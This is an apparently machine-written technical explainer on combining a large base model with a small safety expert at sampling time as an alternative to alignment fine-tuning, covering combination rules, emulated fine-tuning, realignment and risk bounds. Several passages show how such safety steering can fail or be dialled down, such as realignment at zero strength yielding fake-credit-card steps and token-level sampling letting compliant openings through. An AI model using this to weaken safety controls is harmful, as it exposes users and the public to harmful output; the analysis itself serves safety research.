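# Combining models at sampling time as a substitute for alignment training

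## What it means to combine two models while they write

Combining models at sampling time changes what a language model writes without changing the model. Two or more models run side by side on the same text, a formula merges their predictions of the next word, and a program picks the word from the merged prediction. When the aim is safety, developers combine a large, capable model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests with a safety expert, an often much smaller model that has. The method is an alternative to alignment by fine-tuning, the standard practice of retraining the large model until it behaves as its developers intend.

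### How a language model writes

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. A chatbot writes everything this way, so anyone who can alter the probabilities during the process can alter what it writes.

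The neural network produces a logit for each token, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total, so that they sum to one. For example, if there were only three tokens, with logits 2.5, 0.7 and 1.8, the exponentials would be about 12.2, 2.0 and 6.0, and the probabilities about 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Because exponentials turn addition into multiplication, adding two models' logits is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities and rescaling, so combining models often takes only one line of arithmetic in code.

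### What fine-tuning changes, and why someone might avoid it

Developers train a base model only to predict text, usually from the web, so it continues a prompt rather than answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a note about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

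This further training is called fine-tuning. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, using a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In instruction tuning, the examples are requests paired with good responses, including refusals of illegal or immoral requests. In preference alignment, each request comes with two responses, one chosen and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen one. In one example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a parent whose daughter is home alone asks the model to chat with her as if it were the parent. The chosen response begins with "Sorry" and the rejected one with "Sure", and much of what safety training does is visible in that first token.

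Fine-tuning is expensive. Lambert writes that training a language model often involves tens to hundreds of people and millions of dollars, and that a single experiment on the reinforcement-learning stage can take 10,000 to 100,000 hours of processor time. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's weights, which many developers keep private. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) add in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* that direct tuning sometimes lowers performance on tasks that depend on knowledge. Finally, a fine-tuned model has the same trained-in level of caution for every user, whereas an operator can adjust that level at run time when combining models.

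*Beyond Tokens*, a survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), lists several ways to steer a model without retraining it, including writing better prompts, editing the network's internal activity, and acting on the output probabilities. Combining models belongs in the last group. It requires running every model for every token, and the models need a shared list of tokens or a way to translate between lists. The operator also needs to see the large model's probabilities, which a company selling access to a closed model may not reveal.

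### Three rules for combining

Write B(x) for the probability that the base model gives to a token x, and E(x) for the probability that the safety expert gives it. The sum rule takes a weighted average, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

Sum: w · B(x) + (1 − w) · E(x)

The product rule raises each probability to a weight and multiplies. The results no longer sum to one, so the rule divides them by their total, Z:

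Product: B(x)^w · E(x)^(1−w) / Z

The ratio rule needs a third model, the anti-expert, with probabilities A(x). This is either the expert's untuned counterpart or a deliberately bad model. The rule multiplies the base model's probability by expert over anti-expert:

Ratio: B(x) · (E(x) / A(x))^α / Z

Here Z is again the total that makes the results sum to one, and α is the guidance strength. At α = 0 the base model is unchanged.

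Suppose a user asks for something harmful and the response can begin with only one of three tokens. The table shows the three models' probabilities for these tokens and the result of applying each rule, with w = ½ for the sum and product rules and α = 1 for the ratio rule.

| First token | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Sum | Product | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 30.1% | 5.4% | 0.1% |
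| "Sorry" | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 67.9% | 96.2% |
| "The" | 0.3 | 0.049 | 0.4 | 17.5% | 26.7% | 3.7% |

With this weight, the sum rule leaves "Sure" with at least half of its original 60% probability. Even if the expert gave "Sure" a probability of zero, the combined probability would be 30%.

Under the product rule, a low probability from either model lowers the result. With weights of one half, the rule multiplies the square roots of the two models' probabilities, which gives 0.024 for "Sure", 0.308 for "Sorry" and 0.121 for "The". These add up to 0.454, and dividing by that total gives "Sure" a probability of 5.4%. The total also measures the models' overlap, or how much probability they place on the same outputs, and would equal one if the models were identical.

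The ratio rule multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a correction. For "Sure" the correction is 0.001/0.5, which divides its probability by 500. For "Sorry" the correction is 9.5, and for "The" it is about 0.12. After rescaling, the probability of "Sure" is roughly 1 in 800.

The anti-expert accounts for only part of the difference between 5.4% and 0.1%. In this example, the exponents matter more than the choice between product and ratio. The product rule at equal weights uses the square root of the expert's probability, while the ratio rule at α = 1 uses the full probability. Multiplying the base model's and expert's probabilities without taking roots lowers "Sure" to about 0.5%, even without an anti-expert. The ratio rule at α = ½ gives "Sure" a probability of 6.1%, slightly worse than the product rule's 5.4%.

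The anti-expert makes the correction selective. Where the expert and anti-expert assign a token the same probability, the correction is one, and the base model's probability changes only through rescaling. A small expert has weak knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or French history. This weakness affects the large model's probabilities at every token under the product rule, but it largely cancels under the ratio rule if the anti-expert shares it, leaving the change that safety training made.

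The sum and product rules also avoid different kinds of error, which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence makes exact. It measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's over all possible outputs, weighted by P's probability. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it grows large when P often produces something that Q gives almost no probability. Its value usually depends on which distribution is P and which is Q. In the example, the divergence from the base model to the expert is about 4.2 (in natural logarithms), because the base model produces "Sure" 60% of the time and the expert gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence from the expert to the base model is only about 2.0.

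Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* how each rule follows from one of these two orders. The sum rule gives the distribution that minimises the weighted total divergence from the component models to the combined distribution, which heavily penalises leaving out anything that a component often produces. The product rule minimises the divergence from the combined distribution to the components, which heavily penalises producing anything that a component almost rules out. A safety expert is valuable mostly for what it almost rules out, so there is reason to expect little from the sum rule.

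All of these formulas can be applied to the next token or to a whole text, with different results. Researchers nearly always apply them to the next token, because nobody can add up a total over every possible text. Chan and colleagues showed the difference in a toy case using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They gave it two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting probabilities in the hope of finding people who are both. Multiplying token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured "Carl Sagan". They then scored the completions under a prompt that asked outright for someone who is both a physicist and an author. The whole-text scores correlated with these scores at 0.958 and the token-level scores at 0.090,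 which is indistinguishable from no correlation. This is one small experiment with an old model, but it suggests that a whole-text formula may not describe what a token-by-token sampler does.

### Where the method comes from

The product rule's modern name comes from Hinton (1999), *Products of Experts*. Hinton objected that averaging always makes distributions vaguer. A product can be much sharper than any of its components, because each component needs to enforce only one constraint while the others enforce the rest. For sentences, one expert might check that tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number. Hinton (2002), *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, explains multiplication as a procedure in which each expert draws an output independently, and all of them redraw until their outputs match. With the base model and expert of the example,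 a match would occur about once in nine rounds, and 86% of the matches would be "Sorry".

Hinton trained his experts together so that they would learn to disagree about wrong outputs. Safety combinations usually join models that different people trained separately, so they are closer to the logarithmic opinion pool, an older method he also discusses, which takes a weighted average of several models' log-probabilities. He gives an inequality showing that the pool's KL divergence from the true distribution is never larger than the weighted average of its members' divergences, and it falls further below that average the more the members disagree. The pool can still be worse than its best member.

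*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used the ratio rule to reduce toxic text from GPT-2 Large. The expert was a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. The anti-expert was another copy, fine-tuned on about 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic. The guidance strength was 2. The test used 10,000 harmless prompts with 25 short continuations each, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 0.520 for the base model alone. The combination lowered it to between 0.118 and 0.128, depending on the size of the expert and anti-expert, and the smallest pair did best. Sampling from the expert by itself gave 0.464, so most of the reduction came from the contrast between expert and anti-expert. The text became somewhat less fluent by the automatic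 measure, though human raters judged it as fluent as the base model's.

The same experiment included an early comparison with training. Continuing to train GPT-2 on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus lowered the figure only to 0.360. This is a weak baseline by present standards because the training used no examples of refusals and no preference data. The task was also limited, since continuing a harmless sentence politely is much easier than refusing a harmful request.

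Liu and colleagues let the guides reweight only the base model's most likely tokens, meaning the smallest set whose probabilities total at least 0.9. This keeps out strange tokens, but it can also block a refusal. In the three-token example, the set contains only "Sure" and "The", so no expert could bring back "Sorry" at any guidance strength.

Later work applied the ratio rule more broadly. In proxy-tuning, Liu and colleagues used a small chat model as the expert and its untuned version as the anti-expert. Emulated fine-tuning uses the same rule, derived from the mathematics of preference training.

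The word "expert" can be confusing because it also refers to parts of a single model. Many current language models contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small routing component sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. These sub-networks are trained together, and none of them produces its own next-token probabilities. Confusingly, older papers also use "mixture of experts" for the sum rule.

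### The question and the evidence that bears on it

Whether a base model joined to a safety expert can replace a model that its developers have aligned by fine-tuning depends largely on the standard it must meet. Matching the fine-tuned model's average scores on ordinary requests is a different standard from holding up against someone determined to extract a harmful answer.

A proof can establish what distribution a rule defines and how much unsafe output the rule can let through, given assumptions about the expert, but it cannot establish that any real expert meets those assumptions. Experiments that compare combined models with fine-tuned ones measure how close they come in practice, though only on the requests researchers included. A safety expert also has to predict from text that another model is writing, which may differ greatly from its own training data, and tests under this distribution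 shift check whether its probabilities are still meaningful. Researchers use attacks to search for the worst case, but a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one because a better attack might succeed. Other studies apply both combination and fine-tuning to the same model. If adding a safety expert makes a fine-tuned model safer still, the two methods have at least partly different effects, and replacing one with the other would lose some of the benefit.

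## Theory: when a combined model equals a fine-tuned one

Under some conditions, a combined model and a fine-tuned model define exactly the same distribution, which is the main theoretical reason to think the combined model could replace the fine-tuned one. The argument starts from the objective that preference training maximises.

### The optimum of preference training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, developers build a reward model that gives each response y a score r(y), higher for responses that people would choose. They then adjust the language model to raise its average score. With no other constraint, this tends to produce odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If B is the starting model and T the tuned one, they maximise

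Objective: average of r(y) over T's responses − β · KL(T to B)

KL(T to B) is the divergence from the tuned model to the starting model, and β is the price of each unit of it. The best possible T has a simple form:

T(y) = B(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here B(y) is the probability of the whole response y, and Z is a total over every possible response. Call the right-hand side T*. For any T, the objective equals β · log Z minus β times the divergence from T to T*. The first term does not depend on T, and the divergence is never negative, so T* maximises the objective. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, a 2025 paper, accordingly describes this kind of training as minimising the divergence to a reward-weighted version of the starting model.

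Suppose that, on some harmful prompt, the starting model complies 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and that the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. The optimum refuses 23% of the time with β = 1, 45% with β = 0.5, 86% with β = 0.25, and 99.96% with β = 0.1. No positive β brings compliance to zero. The relative probabilities among refusals, and among compliant responses, stay the same as in the starting model, so the optimum changes how often the model refuses but keeps its way of writing each kind of response.

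The formula also works in reverse. Anyone who has a tuned model and its untuned version can solve for the reward:

r(y) = β · log(T(y)/B(y)) + β · log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which response scores higher. The remaining term, log(T(y)/B(y)), is called the implicit reward, with β absorbed into its scale. The logarithms of the corrections in the earlier three-token example are implicit rewards. Dividing the probability of "Sure" by 500 corresponds to a reward of −6.2, and multiplying that of "Sorry" by 9.5 corresponds to a reward of about +2.3.

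Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that this works for any tuned model, including one whose developers never used a reward. But T can be written as B times T/B for any two models that give every text some probability, so being able to write it this way is no evidence that the resulting reward measures safety or anything else of interest.

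A related theorem applies to experts used without an anti-expert. Two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimum, and *GenARM* (2024) proves that every such family of rewards contains one that equals the log-probability of some language model. In principle, then, a single expert could encode any safety reward, but developers would have to train it for that purpose. An ordinary chat model also assigns low log-probability to long or unusual texts, even harmless ones, so a combination that uses that log-probability as a reward will penalise them.

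### Moving the reward to a larger model

Emulated fine-tuning takes the implicit reward from a small pair of models and applies it to a large one. If E is the small tuned model, A its untuned version and B the large base model, putting log(E/A) into the formula for the optimum gives

B(y) · E(y)/A(y) / Z

This is the ratio rule at a guidance strength of 1. For the Llama 2 family, Mitchell and colleagues add the log-probabilities of the 70-billion-parameter base model and the 7-billion chat model, then subtract those of the 7-billion base model. They illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model's probabilities favour places over dates, as the question requires, but not the right city. The small base model spreads its probability over his birth year and two possible cities. The ratio between them therefore favours places in general, and multiplying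 the large base model's probabilities by it makes the correct city the most likely answer.

If B and A are the same model, they cancel and the formula returns E exactly. In the useful case, where B is larger than A, the formula still defines a valid distribution, but we have to assume that it matches a fine-tuned version of B. It does if fine-tuning the large model would have produced the same implicit reward as fine-tuning the small one, up to a constant for each prompt.

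This is true in the ideal case, where developers train both models against one fixed reward model with the same β and both runs reach the optimum. The implicit reward would then be r/β at either size. But training runs may stop well short of the optimum. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, fits the implicit reward directly to pairs of chosen and rejected responses, so the two models have no separate reward model to share and each learns its own implicit reward.

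Research on how implicit rewards generalise gives some grounds for doubt. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of a response. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same preference data with the same loss. When they paraphrased or translated the test responses, the explicit models were usually better at picking the response people had preferred. On mathematics and code, which were absent from the preference data, the implicit models did as well or better. They explain the pattern by showing that raising the implicit reward of one response raises the probability of its particular tokens, and may leave unchanged or even lower the reward of a response with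 the same meaning but different wording.

This matters for emulated fine-tuning because the large model will often phrase things differently from the texts the two small models were trained on. The evidence is indirect, since Razin and colleagues measured how well the rewards rank finished responses and did not use them to guide another model's writing.

In the same work, Razin and colleagues also proved that an implicit reward can separate right from wrong answers even if the tuned model almost never produces a right one. They then trained a model of 1 billion parameters to judge Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. In new networks, it picked the valid route over the invalid one 99.3% of the time, yet it failed to generate a single valid route itself. A small safety expert may therefore be able to score what a large model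 writes even if it cannot write at that level.

### Changing the penalty after training

Decoding-time realignment starts from a model that developers have already aligned and adjusts how strongly the alignment applies. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derived it from the same optimum. Training with penalty β multiplies the starting model B by exp(r/β). Training with penalty β/λ would multiply it by exp(λr/β), which is the same factor raised to the power λ. Since that factor is proportional to T/B, the model that would have come from the other penalty is

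B(y) · (T(y)/B(y))^λ / Z = B(y)^(1−λ) · T(y)^λ / Z

This combination is the product rule with weight 1−λ on the starting model and λ on the aligned model. It is also the ratio rule at guidance strength λ, with the starting model as both the base model and the anti-expert. It returns the starting model at λ = 0 and the aligned model at λ = 1. Values above 1 extrapolate past the aligned model, imitating a training run with a lighter penalty.

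In the refusal example, training at β = 0.5 gave 45% refusals. Setting λ = 2 should reproduce training at β = 0.25. Refusals get a weight of 0.45²/0.1, or about 2.03, and compliance gets 0.55²/0.9, or about 0.34. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 gives 86% refusals, the same as training at β = 0.25 from the start.

Liu and colleagues illustrated the effect by asking Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the response gave steps. At λ = 1/6 it included disapproval of crime but still gave a general overview, and at λ = 1 it advised against making the card. At λ = 10 the response still contained a warning, but words began to run together.

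At the level of whole responses, realignment assumes only that the aligned model is the optimum for its penalty. It does not assume that a reward transfers between models of different sizes. However, it requires a large model that has already been fine-tuned, so the derivation alone cannot justify skipping fine-tuning.

It also does not cover the product of a large base model B and a separately trained small expert E, even though the formula looks the same. If E replaces T, the reward becomes log(E/B), which includes every difference between the two models. Suppose the large model gives a correct but obscure fact a probability of 0.6 and the small one gives it 0.05. The small model's ignorance then counts as a reward of −2.5, exactly as if safety training had discouraged the fact. The combined model is still optimal for some reward, as every model is, but nobody would have chosen to train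 on that reward.

### Why sampling one token at a time misses the target

All these formulas describe whole responses, but samplers apply them one token at a time and rescale at each step. Mitchell et al. and Liu et al. both describe this as an approximation.

A case with two steps is enough to show the error. A base model and an expert each give probability 0.5 to two openings, A and B. After A, the base model gives the next token x a probability of 0.9 and y a probability of 0.1, while the expert gives x 0.1 and y 0.9. After B, the two models agree about everything. The product rule with weights of one half then gives these results:

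| Text | Base model | Expert | Token-level product | String-level product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then x | 0.45 | 0.05 | 25% | 18.75% |
| A, then y | 0.05 | 0.45 | 25% | 18.75% |
| B, then anything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 62.5% |

The string-level column takes the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities for each complete text. Each of the two texts that begin with A gets a weight of √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15, so A has a total weight of 0.3 against 0.5 for B, and a probability of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The token-level sampler chooses the opening first. Both models give A a probability of 0.5 at that step, so the combined probability is also 0.5, and differences between the models on later tokens cannot change it.

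The same example applies to safety if A is a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is", x is the harmful detail the base model would add next, y is a harmless substitute, and B is a refusal. The models disagree about how to continue A, which makes compliance less likely under the string-level product but not under the token-level product. If the disagreement is sharper, with one model giving x a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the string-level probability of A falls to 17%. With ten disagreements of the original size in a row, it falls to 0.6%. The token-level probability stays at 50% in both cases. The expert still influences each later token, so these compliant openings may lead to muddled answers more often than fully harmful ones.

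Exact sampling would not always be safer. If the two models assigned different probabilities to the continuations of a refusal but similar probabilities to the continuations of a compliant answer, the string-level product would shift probability towards compliance. This could happen with a base model that often continues "Sorry" with an apology for a late reply and then a helpful answer.

The error can be calculated exactly. At each step, the token-level sampler divides the combined weights by their total so that the probabilities sum to one. A text's string-level weight is its token-level probability multiplied by the product of these totals. In the example, the total is 0.6 after A and 1 after B. The two methods agree when the product is the same for every complete text. This holds for realignment at λ = 0 or λ = 1, and for emulated fine-tuning with a base model of the same size as the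 expert, because every total is one. In other cases, the methods are not guaranteed to agree.

The gap appears even with a single model. Squaring a model's probabilities is the same as multiplying the model by itself. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du proved that applying a power at each token generally gives a different distribution from applying it to whole texts. Suppose one opening has probability 0.4 and only one continuation, while another has probability 0.6 split evenly over six continuations. Squaring at each token gives the first opening a probability of 31%. Squaring whole texts gives it 73%, because each of the six texts with the other opening shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

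*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the entire difference is one factor per token, which reflects the expected likelihood of what follows that token, and that the difference disappears at the last token. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) relates the factor to how concentrated the continuations are. To match the string-level distribution at a given step, a sampler needs information about the continuations of every candidate token, which next-token probabilities alone do not provide.

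### What an exact sampler would need

For a reward-weighted base model, the missing information is the soft value of each partial text. This is the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might finish the text. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a sampler reproduces the reward-weighted model exactly if it multiplies each next-token probability by the exponential of the soft value that the token leads to, and then rescales. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) derives a similar rule from an objective that penalises divergence at each token. Its sampler adds a value to the frozen model's logits, based on the expected reward if the base model finishes the response.

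The ratio rule already takes some account of what is likely to follow a token. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the implicit reward of a partial text, log(E/A) up to that point, measures how far the text's value has risen since the prompt. A small expert's low probability for "Sure" thus reflects the harmful responses that tend to follow "Sure", and the combined model inherits this.

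But the value averages over the small untuned model's continuations, while the exact sampler needs the average over the large model's. Suppose the small model cannot finish a dangerous recipe because it lacks the chemistry, so its continuations after "Sure" are mostly harmless nonsense. Their rewards are not especially low, so the correction to "Sure" is too weak for a large model that can supply a working recipe. It follows from the algebra that even a perfect reward for finished texts would not prevent this, but how often it happens is an empirical question.

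One could instead train a separate network to estimate the large model's soft values. Madhow and colleagues bound the resulting error in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If r/β always lies between −R and R, the error is at most e^(2R)/2 times the square root of the summed squared errors in the value estimates. That multiplier is about 27 for R = 2 and about 11,000 for R = 5. Since total variation never exceeds one, the bound is of little use under the light penalty that strong safety training requires, unless the estimates are extremely accurate.

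Their simplest exact procedure draws a token from the base model, accepts it with a probability that depends on the token's estimated value, and draws again if the token is rejected. In the worst case, this takes about e^(2R) attempts per token, or about 55 for R = 2. Their proposed method needs fewer attempts because it adapts the acceptance rule to the text so far, but it introduces a small, controlled error.

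### Correcting the error with sequential Monte Carlo

A sampler can also correct for disagreements after they appear. Sequential Monte Carlo does this by writing several texts in parallel and shifting computation towards the ones that the token-level rule has undervalued. Chan and colleagues built a version of this for combined language models.

1. Start with M empty texts, called particles, and give each the same weight.
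2. Extend every unfinished particle by one token, drawn from the token-level combination.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by the total that the combination rule divided by at that step.
4. Compute the effective number of particles, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals M when all weights are equal and approaches one when a single particle dominates.
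5. If that number has fallen below a threshold, which Chan and colleagues set at 90% of M, draw M particles from the current set in proportion to their weights. Heavy particles are copied and light ones tend to disappear. Then make the weights equal again.
6. Repeat from step 2 until every particle has ended, and pick one in proportion to its weight.

In the two-step example with ten particles, about five would start with A and five with B. After the second token, each A particle has a weight of 0.6 and each B particle a weight of 1. The A particles then hold 3 of the total weight of 8, or 0.375, which is the string-level answer.

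With one particle, the procedure is the same as token-level sampling. As the number of particles grows, the output distribution converges to the string-level distribution. *Power-SMC* (2026) applies the same kind of weighting to a single model's distribution raised to a power.

Convergence can be slow in the cases that matter for safety. Chan and colleagues cite a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis about the simpler method of weighting complete texts without copying any. Under that method, the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence from the target to the sampling distribution. Copying helps, but it can only duplicate texts that have already been sampled. If the token-level rule gives a refusal a probability of 1% at the first token, ten particles include at least one refusal only about 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, all ten comply,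 and reweighting them cannot produce a refusal.

Chan and colleagues timed the procedure on a task that required JSON output. Llama 3.1 8B alone took 0.33 seconds per response, and a token-level combination of two prompts took 1.93 seconds. Sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with 10 particles and 19.54 seconds with 75. Models with different token lists have to be combined byte by byte, which raised the time for 10 particles to between 76 and 155 seconds. Sequential Monte Carlo also makes it hard for a chat service to show each word as the model writes it, because the surviving particle isn't determined until late in the process.

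Zhou and colleagues search over chunks of text instead of combining models at each token. The large model writes several short chunks unaided, a small tuned and untuned pair scores each partial response by its implicit reward, and the search keeps the best few and continues from them. The large model need not share a token list with the small pair, and the operator does not need to see the large model's probabilities. If the chunks are whole responses, this becomes best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score.

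### How much the approximation matters

In the physicist-and-author experiment, only the string-level scores tracked the intended constraint, which suggests a large effect. As in the two-step example, generic openings such as "a" and "my" are likely under both prompts, but few of their continuations are. However, the test favours string-level combination. The two prompts share many first words but few complete answers, and Chan and colleagues only rescored 200 completions that a token-level search had already found.

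The gain was much smaller on tasks with a definite right answer. Chan and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 lists of words to sort and combined its distributions under two prompts with the product rule. Accuracy was 26.2% with token-level sampling and 28.5% with sequential Monte Carlo, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. For the product rule, most of the improvement generally came from the first few particles, with little change beyond ten.

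*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), which multiplies one model's answer probabilities across several chains of reasoning, reports an even weaker effect. A string-level correction with multiple particles mostly changed the surface form of the answers and barely changed task performance. This may be because the factors all come from the same model, which is likely to continue an answer similarly whichever chain of reasoning precedes it.

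Liu and colleagues compared their token-level sampler for realignment with retraining. They trained a small summarisation model with a reward that depended only on length, 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for all others. They then retrained it with several other penalties and imitated each of those runs by changing λ. The retrained and realigned models earned similar rewards and produced similar spreads of lengths, although Liu and colleagues did not expect a perfect match. The result shows that the token-level error need not be large, but a length reward is far simpler than a judgement about harm.

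None of these experiments combined a base model with a safety expert on harmful requests. The two models in the summarisation test shared an origin, and each of the other experiments took every distribution from a single model. A base model that would give instructions and an expert that would refuse disagree far more, and they disagree after the opening, where the token-level error arises. The small effects measured so far are therefore weak evidence that the error would be small when models are combined for safety.

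### A limit on both routes

A result from December 2026 makes it possible to compare fine-tuning and sampling-time methods against the same ceiling. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the optimum raises the average reward by exactly

Gain = β · [KL(T to B) + KL(B to T)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the divergences between the two models in each direction. The proof starts by taking logarithms of the formula for the optimum, which gives log(T/B) = r/β − log Z. Averaging this over the tuned model's responses and subtracting its average over the starting model's responses cancels log Z. The left side becomes the Jeffreys divergence, and the right side becomes the reward gain divided by β. In the refusal example with β = 0.25, the two divergences are 1.58 and 1.45, and a quarter of their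 sum is 0.76, which matches the rise in refusals from 10% to 86%.

Earlier work gave only an upper bound, proportional to the square root of one of the divergences, while the new expression is exact for any reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also rewrote it in a form that can be estimated from the starting model's responses and their scores, usually with fewer than a thousand responses per prompt and no training.

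For a given reward function and a given divergence from the starting model, the same limit on reward applies to fine-tuning and to any combination of models. Neither method therefore has an inherent theoretical advantage in reward, and in practice they differ in how close they get to the limit.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured this for several methods, on summaries and on prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. For the safety task, they started from Zephyr-7B and used a reward model trained on pairs of safer and less safe responses. Best-of-N sampling came close to the limit at every divergence they tested. Standard training methods (DPO and the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO) stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings. At the largest divergence, best-of-N needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt, too many for ordinary use.

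So sampling-time methods can outperform fine-tuning as developers practise it. This gives only limited support for replacing fine-tuning with combined models, because best-of-N's success does not carry over to the product or ratio rule. Best-of-N avoids the token-level error by choosing among finished responses with an explicit reward model. The result also weakens the assumption, used to derive both emulated fine-tuning and realignment, that the tuned model is optimal for the reward developers specified. If training stops well short of that optimum, the implicit reward reflects what the training run achieved, and the combination reproduces the run's shortcomings along with its benefits.

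Errors in the reward affect both routes in the same way. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed that if the reward used for alignment differs from the true reward by ε, the resulting distortion depends on exp(ε/β). In realignment and emulated fine-tuning, raising the guidance strength is equivalent to lowering β. If the implicit reward for a harmful response is too high by 1, that response becomes 2.7 times too likely, relative to correctly scored ones, at a guidance strength of 1, and 148 times too likely at a strength of 5.

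Averaging several rewards reduces their independent errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as the number of reward models n grows, the result approaches what their average reward would give, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A combined model can average the implicit rewards of n expert pairs at sampling time by multiplying the pairs' ratios, each raised to the power 1/n. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the experts share, which are likely when the experts come from the same base model.

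## Theory: what each rule guarantees about unsafe outputs

A combined model can be safe without matching a fine-tuned one. A proof that it rarely produces harmful outputs would be valuable even if no training run would produce the same distribution. Ordinary fine-tuning offers no such proof, so a useful bound on harm would be an advantage of combining models.

For a given prompt, let U be the set of all unsafe responses. The bounds hold for any set, so we don't need to list the members of U. A model's risk is the probability that its response falls in U, written B(U) for the base model and E(U) for the safety expert. The worked example below uses B(U) = 0.2 and E(U) = 0.0001.

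### One family of averages

The sum and product rules belong to a family of formulas known as generalised means. For two models, Chan and colleagues write it as

[w · B(y)^τ + (1 − w) · E(y)^τ]^(1/τ) / Z

The parameter τ controls how far one model's low probability pulls down the result. Setting τ = 1 gives the sum rule, and letting τ approach 0 gives the product rule. As τ goes to minus infinity, the formula approaches the minimum rule, which takes the smaller of the two probabilities and rescales:

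Minimum: min(B(y), E(y)) / Z

Each member of the family minimises a different measure of distance between the combined distribution and the component models. The table lists five members and the probability each gives to "Sure" in the earlier three-token example, where the base model gave it 0.6 and the expert 0.001.

| τ | Rule | "Sure" | What the rule minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| +∞ | Maximum | 32.4% | The largest factor by which any model's probability exceeds the combined one |
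| 1 | Sum | 30.1% | Average KL divergence from the models to the combination |
| 0 | Product | 5.4% | Average KL divergence from the combination to the models |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.75% | Average squared difference, divided by the model's probability |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.67% | The largest factor by which the combined probability exceeds any model's |

Chan and colleagues call the rules with τ at or below 0 consensus-seeking. Under these rules, if any model gives an output zero probability, so does the combination. Rules with τ above 0 are coverage-seeking, and any output that one model can produce remains possible. On their text-generation tasks, consensus-seeking rules such as the product were consistently more accurate than averaging. Those tasks did not measure harm, but the case for consensus is stronger for safety, because the expert can rule out an output by giving it zero probability.

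### Bounds for the sum, product and minimum

The sum rule's risk is the weighted average of the two models' risks, w · B(U) + (1 − w) · E(U). In the worked example, equal weights give a risk of 10%.

For the product rule, the unsafe responses have a combined weight equal to the sum of B(y)^w · E(y)^(1−w) over U. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, caps this at B(U)^w · E(U)^(1−w). Rescaling then divides by the overlap Z:

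Product risk ≤ B(U)^w · E(U)^(1−w) / Z

With equal weights, the numerator is the square root of 0.2 × 0.0001, or about 0.0045. The risk is therefore at most 0.9% if the overlap is 0.5, and at most 45% if the overlap is 0.01.

That is more than twice the base model's own risk, and it can happen when the base model nearly always gives a full answer and the expert nearly always refuses. Each model assigns almost no probability to the other's safe responses, so the product rule removes nearly all of them. An unsafe response with probability 0.2 under the base model and 0.0001 under the expert can then hold almost half of the remaining weight, which makes the combination riskier than either model alone.

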